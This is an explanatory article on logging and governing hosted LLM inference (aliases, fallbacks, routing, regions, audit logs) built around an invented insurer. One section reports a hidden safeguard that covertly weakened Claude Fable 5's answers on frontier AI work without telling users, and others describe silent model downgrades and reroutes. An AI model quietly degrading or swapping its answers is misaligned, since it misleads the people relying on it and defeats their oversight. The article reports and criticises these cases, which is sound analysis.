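# Tracking AI inference across models, regions and customers: monitoring, access control and audit trails

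## How a request reaches a model, and who handles it on the way

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer a request. Companies that use large language models rarely run them themselves. Their software sends text or images to a provider, whose computers send back an answer. On the way, the request passes through several pieces of software, often belonging to different companies, and most of them can change where it goes, what it contains or which model handles it. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers Claude Fable 5.2 in six ways, according to its *Release notes*: directly, twice through Amazon's cloud business AWS, twice through Google Cloud and once through Microsoft. The product name is the same on all six, but the company running the computers and the records available to the customer vary.

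The example here is an invented insurer whose claims assistant serves 40 client firms, including car-hire companies and landlords. Their staff send in photographs and descriptions of damage and receive a draft assessment. The assistant sends 1,000,000 requests a day to two models, through two clouds, in the EU and the US. That is about twelve requests a second, or 25,000 a day for the average firm, across up to eight combinations of model, cloud and location. Each firm is a tenant, meaning that it shares infrastructure with the others and the insurer must keep it separate from them.

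### The path of one request

Suppose a clerk at a car-hire firm uploads a photograph of a dented door to an insurer's application. The application combines the photograph, the claim form and a system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) into a request, which also specifies the model to use (the requested model). One upload may set off several requests, for example to read the photograph, check the policy and draft a letter. A trace is a linked record of all these steps.

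The request first goes to the insurer's gateway, a service through which an organisation sends all its model requests so that rules and logging apply in one place. LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* describes the sequence in one such product. The gateway checks that the caller's key is valid and within its budget, then applies rate limits for the key, the user, the team and the whole server. A router, the software that decides which model, server pool or region handles a request, picks one of a group of deployments that share a model name. The gateway then translates the request into the provider's format and sends it. If the call fails, the router tries another deployment in the same group. If that also fails, it can send the request to a different group, which may contain a different model; this is called a fallback.

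The gateway may change a request before forwarding it. Some providers do not accept a link to an image, so LiteLLM downloads the picture and sends the image data instead. The application's record then contains the link rather than the data the provider received, and whoever controls the link can later change what it points to. LiteLLM also writes its logs only after returning the answer, so that database writes don't slow the request. If it crashes before writing them, the insurer could have no log entry for an answer the clerk received.

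The insurer loses direct control at the provider's endpoint, the network address where the provider accepts requests. A second identity check there verifies the insurer's account, not the clerk. On *Claude Platform on AWS*, which Anthropic runs and AWS bills for, AWS verifies the credentials and passes a signed token to Anthropic.

The request then goes to a region, a named geographic location where a provider runs data centres. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* lists a global endpoint, which uses any region with free capacity, multi-region endpoints for the US or the EU, and regional endpoints, which stay in one region. Customers often have a data residency commitment, which covers where data is stored, processed or both. Modular's *Multi-cloud and cross-region inference* points out that the router must then apply the location rule before it looks for the fastest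 or cheapest region. An endpoint's address doesn't reliably show where inference runs. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) described Claude deployments with a Swedish address whose inference could run anywhere.

Inside the region, the request goes to a pool of servers running copies of the model. One copy can be too large for a single chip. Modular's *What is LLM inference infrastructure?* gives the example of Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) take up about 140 gigabytes and so need at least two 80-gigabyte chips. Copies also keep intermediate results from recent prompts in memory, and a router may send a request to the copy that has already processed the same opening text. In a deployment that Intel documents, a scheduler picks a copy based on queue length, use of this memory and load. So two identical requests sent a second apart can run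 on different machines, and the customer would not normally know.

The chosen copy generates the answer. Safety classifiers, programs that screen for prohibited content, may run before, during or after that step. OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, describes checks for GPT-6 Astra that run alongside an agent's work and can stop a conversation for review. The answer then travels back along the path, usually with an identifier. Claude Platform on AWS attaches two identifiers, one that AWS indexes in its logs and another that Anthropic's support staff use. An application that doesn't save them loses the simplest way to match its records with those of the two companies.

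### Who can see and log what

Up to five parties may be involved in the request: the model developer, the cloud platform, possibly a relay (a third party that resells access to other companies' models), the business customer and the end user. In the example, the insurer is the business customer and the clerk is the end user. Each party may hold a call log, which records who called which model, when and with what settings, or a content log, which contains the prompts and answers.

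The clerk sees only the upload and the reply. The insurer can log everything up to the provider's endpoint and whatever comes back. Only the insurer knows from the start which clerk at which client firm sent a request, and providers learn this only if the insurer tells them. OpenAI accepts a "safety_identifier" for each end user and, since June 2026, has shown customers their blocked requests by that identifier. If the insurer omits it and uses one key for everything, all 40 firms look like a single customer to OpenAI.

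What is visible beyond the endpoint depends on who operates the inference. The table covers the six routes to Claude, based on documentation from Anthropic, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

| Route | Runs the inference | Checks identity and bills | Handles prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API (direct) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic |
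| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Google | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google | Google; for some models also Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Microsoft | Anthropic |

The table simplifies some of these arrangements. For Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic describes itself as the processor of prompts and answers and AWS as the processor of billing and identity data, but AWS simply lists both companies as data processors. On Microsoft Foundry, customers can choose to have Claude hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that Azure machines then process the prompts. Anthropic is still the operator. By contrast, Microsoft operates the OpenAI models it sells on Azure, as InfoQ notes, so a customer cannot tell from the cloud's name alone who is handling the data.

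On Amazon Bedrock, AWS copies the model developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees no logs, prompts or answers, according to AWS's *Data protection*. Under AWS's *Data retention*, AWS stores prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5.2 for up to 30 days and may have its staff review them, but does not pass them to Anthropic. On the Google-managed route, Google Cloud says that Anthropic's safety staff receive prompts and answers in real time for certain advanced models, once the customer has consented and switched sharing on. An insurer that moves a workload from one cloud to the other may therefore change who reads its claims, even if it keeps the same model.

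The logs available to customers on these routes are often off by default. On Claude Platform on AWS, AWS's logging service CloudTrail records inference calls only if the customer configures it to and pays extra. The log in Anthropic's console shows time, model, token counts and status, but no text. On the Google-managed route, Google Cloud can save prompts and answers to a customer's database, but for Claude it does so only on regional endpoints. Anthropic states that these endpoints serve only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, so users of newer Claude models cannot get this log unless one of the documents is out of date. An insurer using a newer model would have to keep the text at its own gateway.

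A relay occupies the same position as a gateway but belongs to a third party. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from AI Ping, a relay that routes calls to many providers. The logs held the model and provider, timings, token counts, the routing policy and sometimes the type of task. AI Ping listed 29 providers, 23 of which offered the models DeepSeek-V3/R1. In one comparison, routing cut the cost of Qwen3-32B by 37.8% relative to buying from the official source, though the study did not establish that the cheaper answers were equally good. Customers generally have to rely on the relay's own records to know which provider handled a request.

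### What "the model" can refer to

"Which model answered?" sounds like a question with one answer. It has at least four, and they can come apart.

The requested model is the easiest detail to log, because the caller supplies its name. Often little else is available. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) could identify the hosted models it tested only by requested name and provider, since the interfaces exposed no fingerprint of the weights. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) had no separate version identifier to report, so it gave the date of collection instead.

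A model name may also be an alias, whose target the provider can change. A snapshot is a dated or numbered version that is meant to stay fixed. OpenAI released the alias "chat-latest" in May 2026 and pointed it at a new snapshot in June, August and October. The spelling of a name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a fixed snapshot. A log that holds only the requested name is therefore enough to identify the snapshot for "claude-sonnet-4-6" but not for "claude-sonnet-4-5".

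The model name in a response is only the provider's assertion about which weights the server loaded. The serving model, which produced the returned answer, should match the snapshot, but a fallback model may have handled the request, or a dishonest provider may have substituted a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026) observes that if the provider does this for only some requests, no single response reveals it. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish claims about a model family, a named variant and a checkpoint (one exact set of released weights), and require evidence about the weights themselves for checkpoint claims. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about the software it is running, could in principle supply some of that evidence.

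The right weights alone do not determine a model's answer, which also depends on the serving configuration. This covers everything besides the weights that affects the answer: system prompt, safeguards, numerical precision, sampling code and hardware. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model ID but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds that some providers run a model at reduced precision or insert their own system prompts.

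These differences can affect an insurance claim. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both released three days earlier. An insurer that assessed a dented door with either model before the fix might get a different result from the same photograph afterwards, and the model name, which did not change, would not explain why. Hardware and routing can have similar effects. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a model served under one name on three types of chip, and a routing fault in 2025 that sent some requests to servers set up for much longer prompts, which gave worse answers.

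Li and colleagues formally define a hosted model as a service object, S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t), where v is the model variant, p the provider, π the protocol, W the usable prompt length, C the price, L the speed, R the reliability and t the time of measurement. They designed the definition to compare suppliers, and it leaves out details an investigator would want, such as the region and the system prompt. Including t seems right because the same model name from the same provider may refer to a different service a week later.

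### Governability

Governing a service of this kind requires the ability to establish what happened, restrict what happens, stop it, and show the evidence to someone else. A company can have some of these abilities without the others.

Investigating what happened can conflict with privacy. Anthropic reported that its privacy controls kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to reproduce the 2025 faults. The conflict is greater under zero data retention (ZDR), where the provider does not keep prompts and answers after processing, subject to stated exceptions, so the customer may have the only copy.

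Restrictions work best at a point every request must pass through. If an Amazon Bedrock account is set to forbid retention and someone calls a model that requires it, AWS blocks the call. But a rule in the insurer's gateway can't stop an employee who uses a provider key to bypass the gateway.

Claude Platform on AWS lets customers set a spending limit. The limit is acceptable for controlling a budget but is a poor way to stop requests in an emergency, because the running total can be about two hours behind. If the insurer sent all its traffic through the platform at an even rate, about 83,000 more requests could go through before the limit took effect.

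The evidence a company can show depends partly on its contracts. AWS's standard compliance programmes and audit reports cover Amazon Bedrock, but AWS warns that they do not cover Claude Platform on AWS. An insurer that planned to give its regulator an AWS audit report could do so only for Claude used through Bedrock.

### An investigator's questions

Suppose that in November one of the car-hire firms, based in the EU, complains to the insurer and to a regulator. It believes that the assistant undervalued a batch of claims in late September, and one of the draft letters contained a claim number belonging to another client. An investigator would want to know:

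- Which requests produced these assessments, and which clerk and which application sent them?
- Which model did the application ask for, which snapshot did that name mean on the day, and did any request fall back to the other model?
- Did the system prompt, the safeguards or anything else in the serving configuration change between the claims and the complaint?
- Which cloud handled each request, in which region did the inference run, and did any of the firm's data leave the EU?
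- How did another client's claim number get into the letter, and whose credentials could reach both firms' data?
- Who outside the insurer received the photographs and letters, and who still has them?
- Is there a log entry for every request in the batch, and could anyone have altered or deleted one?
- Could the insurer have switched the assistant off for this firm alone, and how long would that have taken?
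- Which of the answers can the regulator check without taking the insurer's word, or the provider's?

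## Recording which model answered

When the car-hire firm complains about its September valuations, the insurer first has to establish which model made them. The insurer's log will contain the model name the application sent. Several things can change which model answers after that, and providers report the change in different places or not at all.

### Why the serving model may differ

An alias can point to different models over time, and to different models for different customers on the same day. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that what an alias resolves to "depends on your approved access", so two companies could send the same name and get different models if OpenAI has vetted only one of them for security work. Names in consumer products are even less precise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* covers a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT that kept the old name. A footnote in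 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's Chat mode differs slightly from the version in the API, the interface that software uses. An employee who tests a prompt in ChatGPT may therefore be using a different model from the one the claims assistant will call.

Routers can choose a model by cost or difficulty. A gateway might send short questions to a cheap model and long ones to an expensive one. In ChatGPT, the GPT-5-Auto setting chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. In September 2025, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (lex-au, 2025) reported that some prompts meant for GPT-5-Auto were going to "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model OpenAI had not documented. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT then said the router was for sensitive and emotional topics.

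Usage limits can have the same effect. Vaughan (2026), in *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem*, describes a limit of 160 GPT-5.5 messages every three hours for some ChatGPT subscribers, after which a smaller "mini" model answers while the screen still shows GPT-5.5. Businesses that pay by use through an API more often get an error when they exceed a limit, but their own gateway may then try another model. Intermediaries also switch models during outages. On 20 July 2026 GitHub (2026) reported that it was automatically rerouting GPT-5.3-Codex traffic because its provider was returning errors. The notice advised users to select another model but did not name the one receiving the rerouted traffic.

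Finally, both Anthropic and OpenAI have used safety classifiers that send flagged requests to a less capable model. Providers document this kind of model change best, and it has also caused the most argument.

### When to pin a snapshot

Pinning a model means requesting a specific snapshot by name instead of using an alias. This stops alias updates from changing the model, but routers, limits and fallbacks can still change which model answers. The insurer should pin because a client or regulator may ask months later why two similar dents got different valuations, and because its staff will have tested the assistant on a particular snapshot. An alias is probably fine for a tool that helps employees find documents, since nobody will compare its answers from months apart.

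A company that pins a model misses any improvements the alias would have brought, and the provider eventually withdraws the pinned version. OpenAI will remove "gpt-5.5-cyber-preview" from its API on 1 February 2027 and has told customers to migrate before then. In the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*, a user complained that the replacements used three times as many tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) for worse results, though one angry post is weak evidence about quality. Any company that relies on a snapshot will have to test its successor and explain to clients why the results changed. If it misses the deadline, requests to the pinned name will start to return errors, and a gateway with a fallback rule could send all the traffic to a different model.

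### Anthropic's fallback record

Claude Fable 5 and several other Claude models have classifiers that can decline a request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API then returns HTTP status 200, the standard code for success, with the "stop_reason" field set to "refusal". Monitoring that counts errors will therefore miss these refusals. The response usually also gives a category, such as "cyber", "bio" or "frontier_llm" (help with building competing AI models).

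Customers can ask the API to retry a declined request on another model within the same call. They either name up to three fallback models or choose "default", which lets Anthropic pick one according to the category. Anthropic doesn't publish the default routing for each model and may change its recommendations, so the model behind "default" can change, much as with an alias. An insurer that pins Fable 5 but uses "default" for the fallback hasn't fixed which model will assess a claim if Fable 5 declines the request.

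In Anthropic's example, a customer requests Claude Fable 5 and names Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Fable 5 declines before writing anything and Opus 4.8 answers. The response contains these fields:

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level "model" | claude-opus-4-8 | The model that produced the returned message |
| "fallback" block, "from" | claude-fable-5 | The model that declined, under the name the customer sent |
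| "fallback" block, "to" | claude-opus-4-8 | The resolved ID of the model that took over |
| "fallback" block, "trigger" | refusal, cyber | Why the first model declined |
| "usage.iterations", first entry | message, claude-fable-5, 535 tokens in, 0 out | The declined attempt |
| "usage.iterations", second entry | fallback_message, claude-opus-4-8, 412 tokens in, 264 out | The attempt that answered |
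| Top-level "usage" | 412 tokens in, 264 out | The answering attempt only |

The top-level model name shows which model answered here, but not that another model was tried first. The fallback block records the earlier attempt, but its "from" field repeats whatever name the customer sent. If that name was an alias, the block doesn't identify the snapshot that declined. The "to" field always contains a resolved ID.

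The "usage.iterations" list is the most complete part of the record and can also be used to explain the bill. Anthropic charges for a refusal that comes before any output only in certain categories, including "bio" and "frontier_llm" but not "cyber". In a billed category, the customer in the example would also pay Fable 5's price for the 535 tokens it read, but a cost report based on the top-level figures would leave them out.

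An entry of type "fallback_message" shows that a fallback model ran, but not that it answered. If every model in the list declines, the last one still appears under that type, so the logging code has to check "stop_reason" too. If the fallback model is overloaded, the API doesn't try it and returns the original refusal. Anthropic suggests logging one event for each refusal and one for each answer from a fallback model, and raising an alert when the two counts diverge.

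The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, records fallbacks in its testing software, Inspect. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* states that the API doesn't report the refusal category when a fallback model answers, but Anthropic's example includes it. A company that needs the category should check a few real responses before relying on either source.

Retries inside the API work only on the direct Claude API and on the Anthropic-managed route through Google Cloud. Elsewhere, the customer has to retry the request. Anthropic's software library can do this and inserts the same fallback blocks, but a company that writes its own retry code also has to create its own record. The customer also has to handle rate limits and server errors. If the insurer's gateway switches models after either, Anthropic's response will not show the switch.

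### Two traps in the record

Many applications stream answers, displaying the text as the model writes it. Each stream opens with a "message_start" event that contains a model name. If Fable 5 declines before writing anything, the API waits for the fallback model and puts that model's name in the event. If Fable 5 declines midway, the event has already been sent with Fable 5's name. Opus 4.8 then continues from the partial text, and the reader sees one answer written by two models. Opus 4.8's name appears in the fallback block at the point of the switch and again in "usage.iterations" at the end of the stream. A program that saves only the name in "message_start" will, in that case, attribute the whole answer to Fable 5.

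When the same refusal happens without streaming, the API drops the partial text, and Opus 4.8 answers without seeing it. The result looks as if Fable 5 had declined immediately, except that Fable 5's entry in "usage.iterations" shows output tokens.

Counting fallback blocks also misses later turns that the fallback model answers. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, the API sends further requests straight to the model that answered, provided they also allow fallbacks. Anthropic calls this sticky routing, and it avoids paying for a refusal on every turn. Since no model declined the later turns, they contain no fallback block. Suppose a clerk exchanges six messages with the assistant and Fable 5 declines the second. Opus 4.8 may answer messages two to six, but only the first of those five answers will contain a fallback block.

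The later turns still have a "fallback_message" entry in "usage.iterations", but no entry for Fable 5. UK AISI's software records them as fallbacks with an empty list of handoffs, which seems a sensible way to keep them distinct. Sticky routing isn't guaranteed, so requests may go to Fable 5 again at any turn, and one fallback doesn't establish which model will answer the rest of the conversation.

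To avoid both mistakes, a logger should wait until the response ends before recording the model. If "stop_reason" is "refusal", no model answered. Otherwise, if "usage.iterations" contains a "fallback_message" entry, that entry names the model that finished the answer. Without such an entry, the top-level model name is correct.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex rerouting

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI classed as highly capable at cybersecurity tasks, and it came with classifiers for suspicious activity. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), states that some requests with elevated cyber risk may go automatically to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, told developers that the safeguards might affect them but did not mention another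 model.

After noticing on 12 February that Codex had become slower and felt different, a subscriber turned on detailed logging and posted an entry from the log on the forum Hacker News (*Ask HN*, 2026). OpenAI's server had reported the serving model and its snapshot date in the model field of the completed response, as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", but the subscriber found this only by reading a log meant for debugging. One person's log does not show why OpenAI flagged the traffic or how many others were affected. The subscriber later wrote that the problem had come back even after identity verification.

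OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* confirms that the company rerouted some requests to a different model. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic and acknowledged that it might sometimes flag legitimate work. The page describes on-screen notices in a test version of the command-line program, with other Codex products to follow within days. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes a similar plan to add notices everywhere. So OpenAI was rerouting requests before most Codex products could show it. At the time, the checks applied largely to whole accounts, so one suspicious request could change the model used for ordinary ones. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

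Codex can still reroute requests. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide for its approved-access programme, as of November 2026, safety systems may block, slow or reroute a request, and users may see a message about a fallback model, depending on the product.

Since then, OpenAI has mostly added other measures. In June 2026 it introduced extra checks that could delay answers from GPT-5.6, and it gave users a button to retry on a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI promised that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control", but the promise covers only the retry button. By July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer mentioned the button and described answers as either continuing after the check or not appearing. With GPT-6 Astra, Codex may pause a task and ask the user to review it, while the API stops the task. API customers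 whose requests look like suspicious cyber activity get an error with the code "cyber_policy", which is easy to log.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the two have the same weights but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. From the first day, when a request about cybersecurity or biology triggered these safeguards, Anthropic's apps visibly fell back to Claude Opus 4.8. The API refused such requests by default and gave a reason. On average, under 5% of sessions had a visible fallback, according to The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026).

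Further safeguards applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building training systems or designing chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card's original text, which Anthropic has since replaced. According to that text, these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model. Instead, Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness through methods such as prompt changes, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity while it runs) or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (extra training that changes or adds a small number of weights).

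The safeguard changed the serving configuration, but Fable 5 would still have written the answer. The response would correctly have shown "claude-fable-5" as the top-level model name, no fallback block and a single entry in "usage.iterations". None of these fields describes the serving configuration, so a customer who did machine-learning work with Fable 5 in its first days can't tell from a log whether Anthropic weakened a particular answer.

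Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. At the insurer's volume, 0.03% would be 300 requests a day, but the safeguard would probably have affected none of a claims assistant's requests, because it targeted a kind of work that few customers do. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces a longer extract from the original card, in which Anthropic expected minimal effects on the model's behaviour outside frontier AI development.

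Anthropic limited this work because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company explained why it hid the limit. A visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic thought a hidden one could target requests more narrowly, with very few false positives, and would let it release the model sooner.

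Objections came quickly from people who disagree about much else, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected several. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, feared for research that applies AI to diseases such as cancer. Some of these objections are to the restriction itself and would apply equally if it were visible.

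Anthropic backed down within two days. It apologised, telling Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and that the API would return a reason for the refusal. The system card's changelog records the revision on 11 June. The restriction remains under the category "frontier_llm", though Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it.

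Anthropic seems to have gained little from the secrecy. It warned in June that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, but by September it was measuring few in this category. Probing a visible safeguard also costs money now, because Anthropic charges for these refusals in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

Other providers also adjust a model's behaviour without changing its name. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can refuse requests more readily from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people could therefore send the same prompt to the same model and only one get an answer. A refusal is easier to notice than a weakened answer, but neither can be explained by the model name.

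### Scores from two models

Fallbacks also make it hard to evaluate a model. If Opus 4.8 answers part of a test of Fable 5, the tester has to decide which model to credit with the score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares how independent testers dealt with this in June 2026.

Artificial Analysis counted every answer in its Intelligence Index, whichever model wrote it. Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5 on roughly 8% of the tasks, and the blended score of 64.9 put Fable 5 in first place. That score fairly represents what a customer with fallbacks enabled would receive, but it is a poor measure of Fable 5 itself.

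Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The scores on its overall index were close, at 75.14% with fallbacks and 74.92% without. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallbacks and 55.56% without. The gap of 37.6 percentage points comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Opus 4.8 gave around two fifths of the correct answers in the higher score.

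Agents' Last Exam, which sets long tasks for AI agents, separated the tasks by model. This took extra work because Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded each switch between models in a separate log event instead of in the answer. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 had contributed. The combined rate was 22.0%. If every task counts equally, that implies Opus 4.8 contributed to about 15% of tasks, but the article also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35%. The figures presumably count tasks in different ways.

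When fallbacks are off, UK AISI's software usually scores a refused task as zero by default, the same as a task the model tried and failed. Testers can set it to raise an error instead. Scores that mix two models' answers also appear in other companies' comparisons. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 58.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 on a health benchmark, but according to a footnote, Claude Opus 5 answered the questions that Fable 5.1 refused.

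The fallback rate depends heavily on the subject. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) put 500 ordinary health questions to Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June, and 243 (48.6%) went to Opus 4.8. The share was 88.9% for questions about cancer and zero for questions about treatment. Anthropic's average of under 5% of sessions would have been a very bad guide for a health service. These figures are from the first days of the release, and Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers. Even so, an insurer whose clients report injuries as well as damage should measure its own fallback rate for each type of claim.

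### What to store for each attempt

The insurer should keep one record per attempt, because a single request can involve two models and a single "model" column can't hold both. Each record needs the name the application sent, the model reported for that attempt, the field the reported name came from, the reason the model ran, how the attempt ended and how many tokens it used. A shared identifier should link the attempts that belong to one request. If a provider doesn't report the serving model, the record should contain "not reported". Some software fills in the requested name instead, which makes it impossible to tell a confirmed model from an assumed one.

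Suppose that on 24 September a clerk at the car-hire firm reports a car stolen by thieves who had copied its electronic key. The assistant asks Claude Fable 5 to draft a letter, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the named fallback, and streams the answer. After two sentences a classifier mistakes the description of the theft for a request about hacking, and Opus 4.8 finishes the letter. Ten minutes later the clerk asks for a shorter version in the same conversation, and sticky routing sends the request directly to Opus 4.8. The insurer should then have three records:

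| | Letter, attempt 1 | Letter, attempt 2 | Shorter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name sent | claude-fable-5 | claude-fable-5 | claude-fable-5 |
| Model reported | claude-fable-5 | claude-opus-4-8 | claude-opus-4-8 |
| Source of that name | "message" entry | "fallback_message" entry | "fallback_message" entry |
| Why this model ran | First choice | Refusal by Fable 5, category "cyber" | Sticky routing |
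| How it ended | Refused after two sentences | Finished the letter | Finished |
| Tokens in / out | 1,900 / 60 | 1,960 / 340 | 2,350 / 210 |

With records like these for the whole batch, the insurer can sort the disputed valuations by serving model and check whether the low ones came mainly from Opus 4.8.

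## Recording and restricting where a request ran

The car-hire firm also asked whether any of its data left the EU. The insurer may have promised that "EU data stays in the EU", but that promise involves four locations: where the request enters the provider's network, where the model runs, where the provider keeps any copy of the photograph and the letter (which could be either of the first two), and where the log of the call is stored. Providers make separate commitments about each location, and customers can check some of them much more easily than others.

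### A call from Zurich that ran in Spain

Amazon Bedrock gives customers an unusually precise record of where a model ran. With its cross-region inference, a customer can send a request to one region and have another region run the model. Instead of a model ID, the customer sends the ID of an inference profile, which combines a model with a set of regions. In AWS's terms, the source region is the one that receives the request, and a destination region is any region that may run it. Bedrock chooses the destination mainly by available capacity.

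AWS's *Unlocking AI flexibility in Switzerland* prints part of the CloudTrail record of a call made through the Zurich region on 7 October 2025. These fields show where it went:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "awsRegion" | eu-central-2 (Zurich) | The region that received the call and recorded it |
| "modelId" | An EU profile for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The set of regions the customer agreed to |
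| "inferenceRegion" | eu-south-2 (Spain) | The region where the model ran |

Anyone who searched the log by "awsRegion" alone would conclude that the request never left Switzerland. Response times wouldn't reveal the detour either, because an answer usually takes seconds and the typical network delay between Zurich and Spain is 29 milliseconds, according to AWS.

The "inferenceRegion" field appears only when inference leaves the source region, as Nocaj and Rollwagen show in *Implementing Cross-Region Inference with Amazon Bedrock while Maintaining Your Landing Zone Structure*. A search for calls with an EU value in this field would therefore miss every call that ran in its source region. Streamed answers add a second event when the stream ends, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. That event also contains "inferenceRegion", under a different heading. Counting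 both events would count each streamed call twice, so the insurer should count only events of type "AwsApiCall".

Bedrock also has two endpoints with different logging. CloudTrail records ordinary inference calls on the older endpoint, bedrock-runtime, by default and shows the last 90 days. It records them on the newer one, bedrock-mantle, only if the customer switches this on and pays for it, as AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* explains. AWS's example record for the newer endpoint has no "inferenceRegion" field. The call in the example may have stayed in its source region, but the insurer should ask AWS before treating a missing field on this endpoint as evidence that a call did so.

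### What "EU" means in a profile

AWS never changes the list of regions in a geographic profile, such as the EU one. To add a region, it publishes a new profile with a new ID, so data can't go to a new region until the customer changes its settings. A global profile can use any commercial region that supports the model. That list grows as AWS adds regions, so it could later include countries that weren't on it when a customer checked.

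Depending on the source region, a fixed list can still include regions outside the EU. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Unlocking AI flexibility in Europe* (2026), a repost of an article by AWS staff, says that calls from an EU region can run only in EU regions, but calls from London can also run in London, and calls from Zurich in Zurich. The "eu." prefix on a profile ID therefore guarantees EU processing only when "awsRegion" is also in the EU. If the insurer ran its gateway in London, it could process German claims in Britain even if every request used an EU profile.

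The list also varies by model. In Nocaj and Rollwagen's example, the EU profile for Amazon's Nova Pro covers four regions, while the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers six, plus Zurich for calls made from there. Customers can look up a profile's regions with a command, and should read the full list it returns. In the output AWS prints for Zurich, the one-line description names six regions but not Zurich, which appears only in the list underneath. A region outside Europe can also belong to two geographies. AWS's *Regional availability by models* notes that for requests from Sydney, the prefix "au" keeps them in Australia, while "apac" allows any supported region in Asia Pacific.

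### Blocking a single region

Suppose the insurer decides that EU claims may run anywhere in the profile except Spain. It could block Spain with a service control policy, an AWS rule that applies across a company's accounts. But this would also stop requests from running in the other regions, because Bedrock needs permission to use the model in every destination region in the profile. AWS warns that a request will fail if the policy blocks even one.

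Nocaj and Rollwagen used a policy that allowed only Frankfurt and Northern Virginia. When they made a call from Frankfurt with an EU profile, Bedrock refused it with an error about the model in Paris. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* describes the failure as happening when Bedrock tries to route to a blocked region. On that reading, some requests might get through, which could be harder to diagnose than a complete failure.

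The usual fix is to exempt requests that arrive through the EU profile. The policy still blocks direct calls to a model in Spain, but the profile can use Spain again. The insurer can't remove a region from an AWS profile, so if it must avoid Spain, it has to call a single region, where fewer models are available. A profile can also use regions the customer has never enabled in its account.

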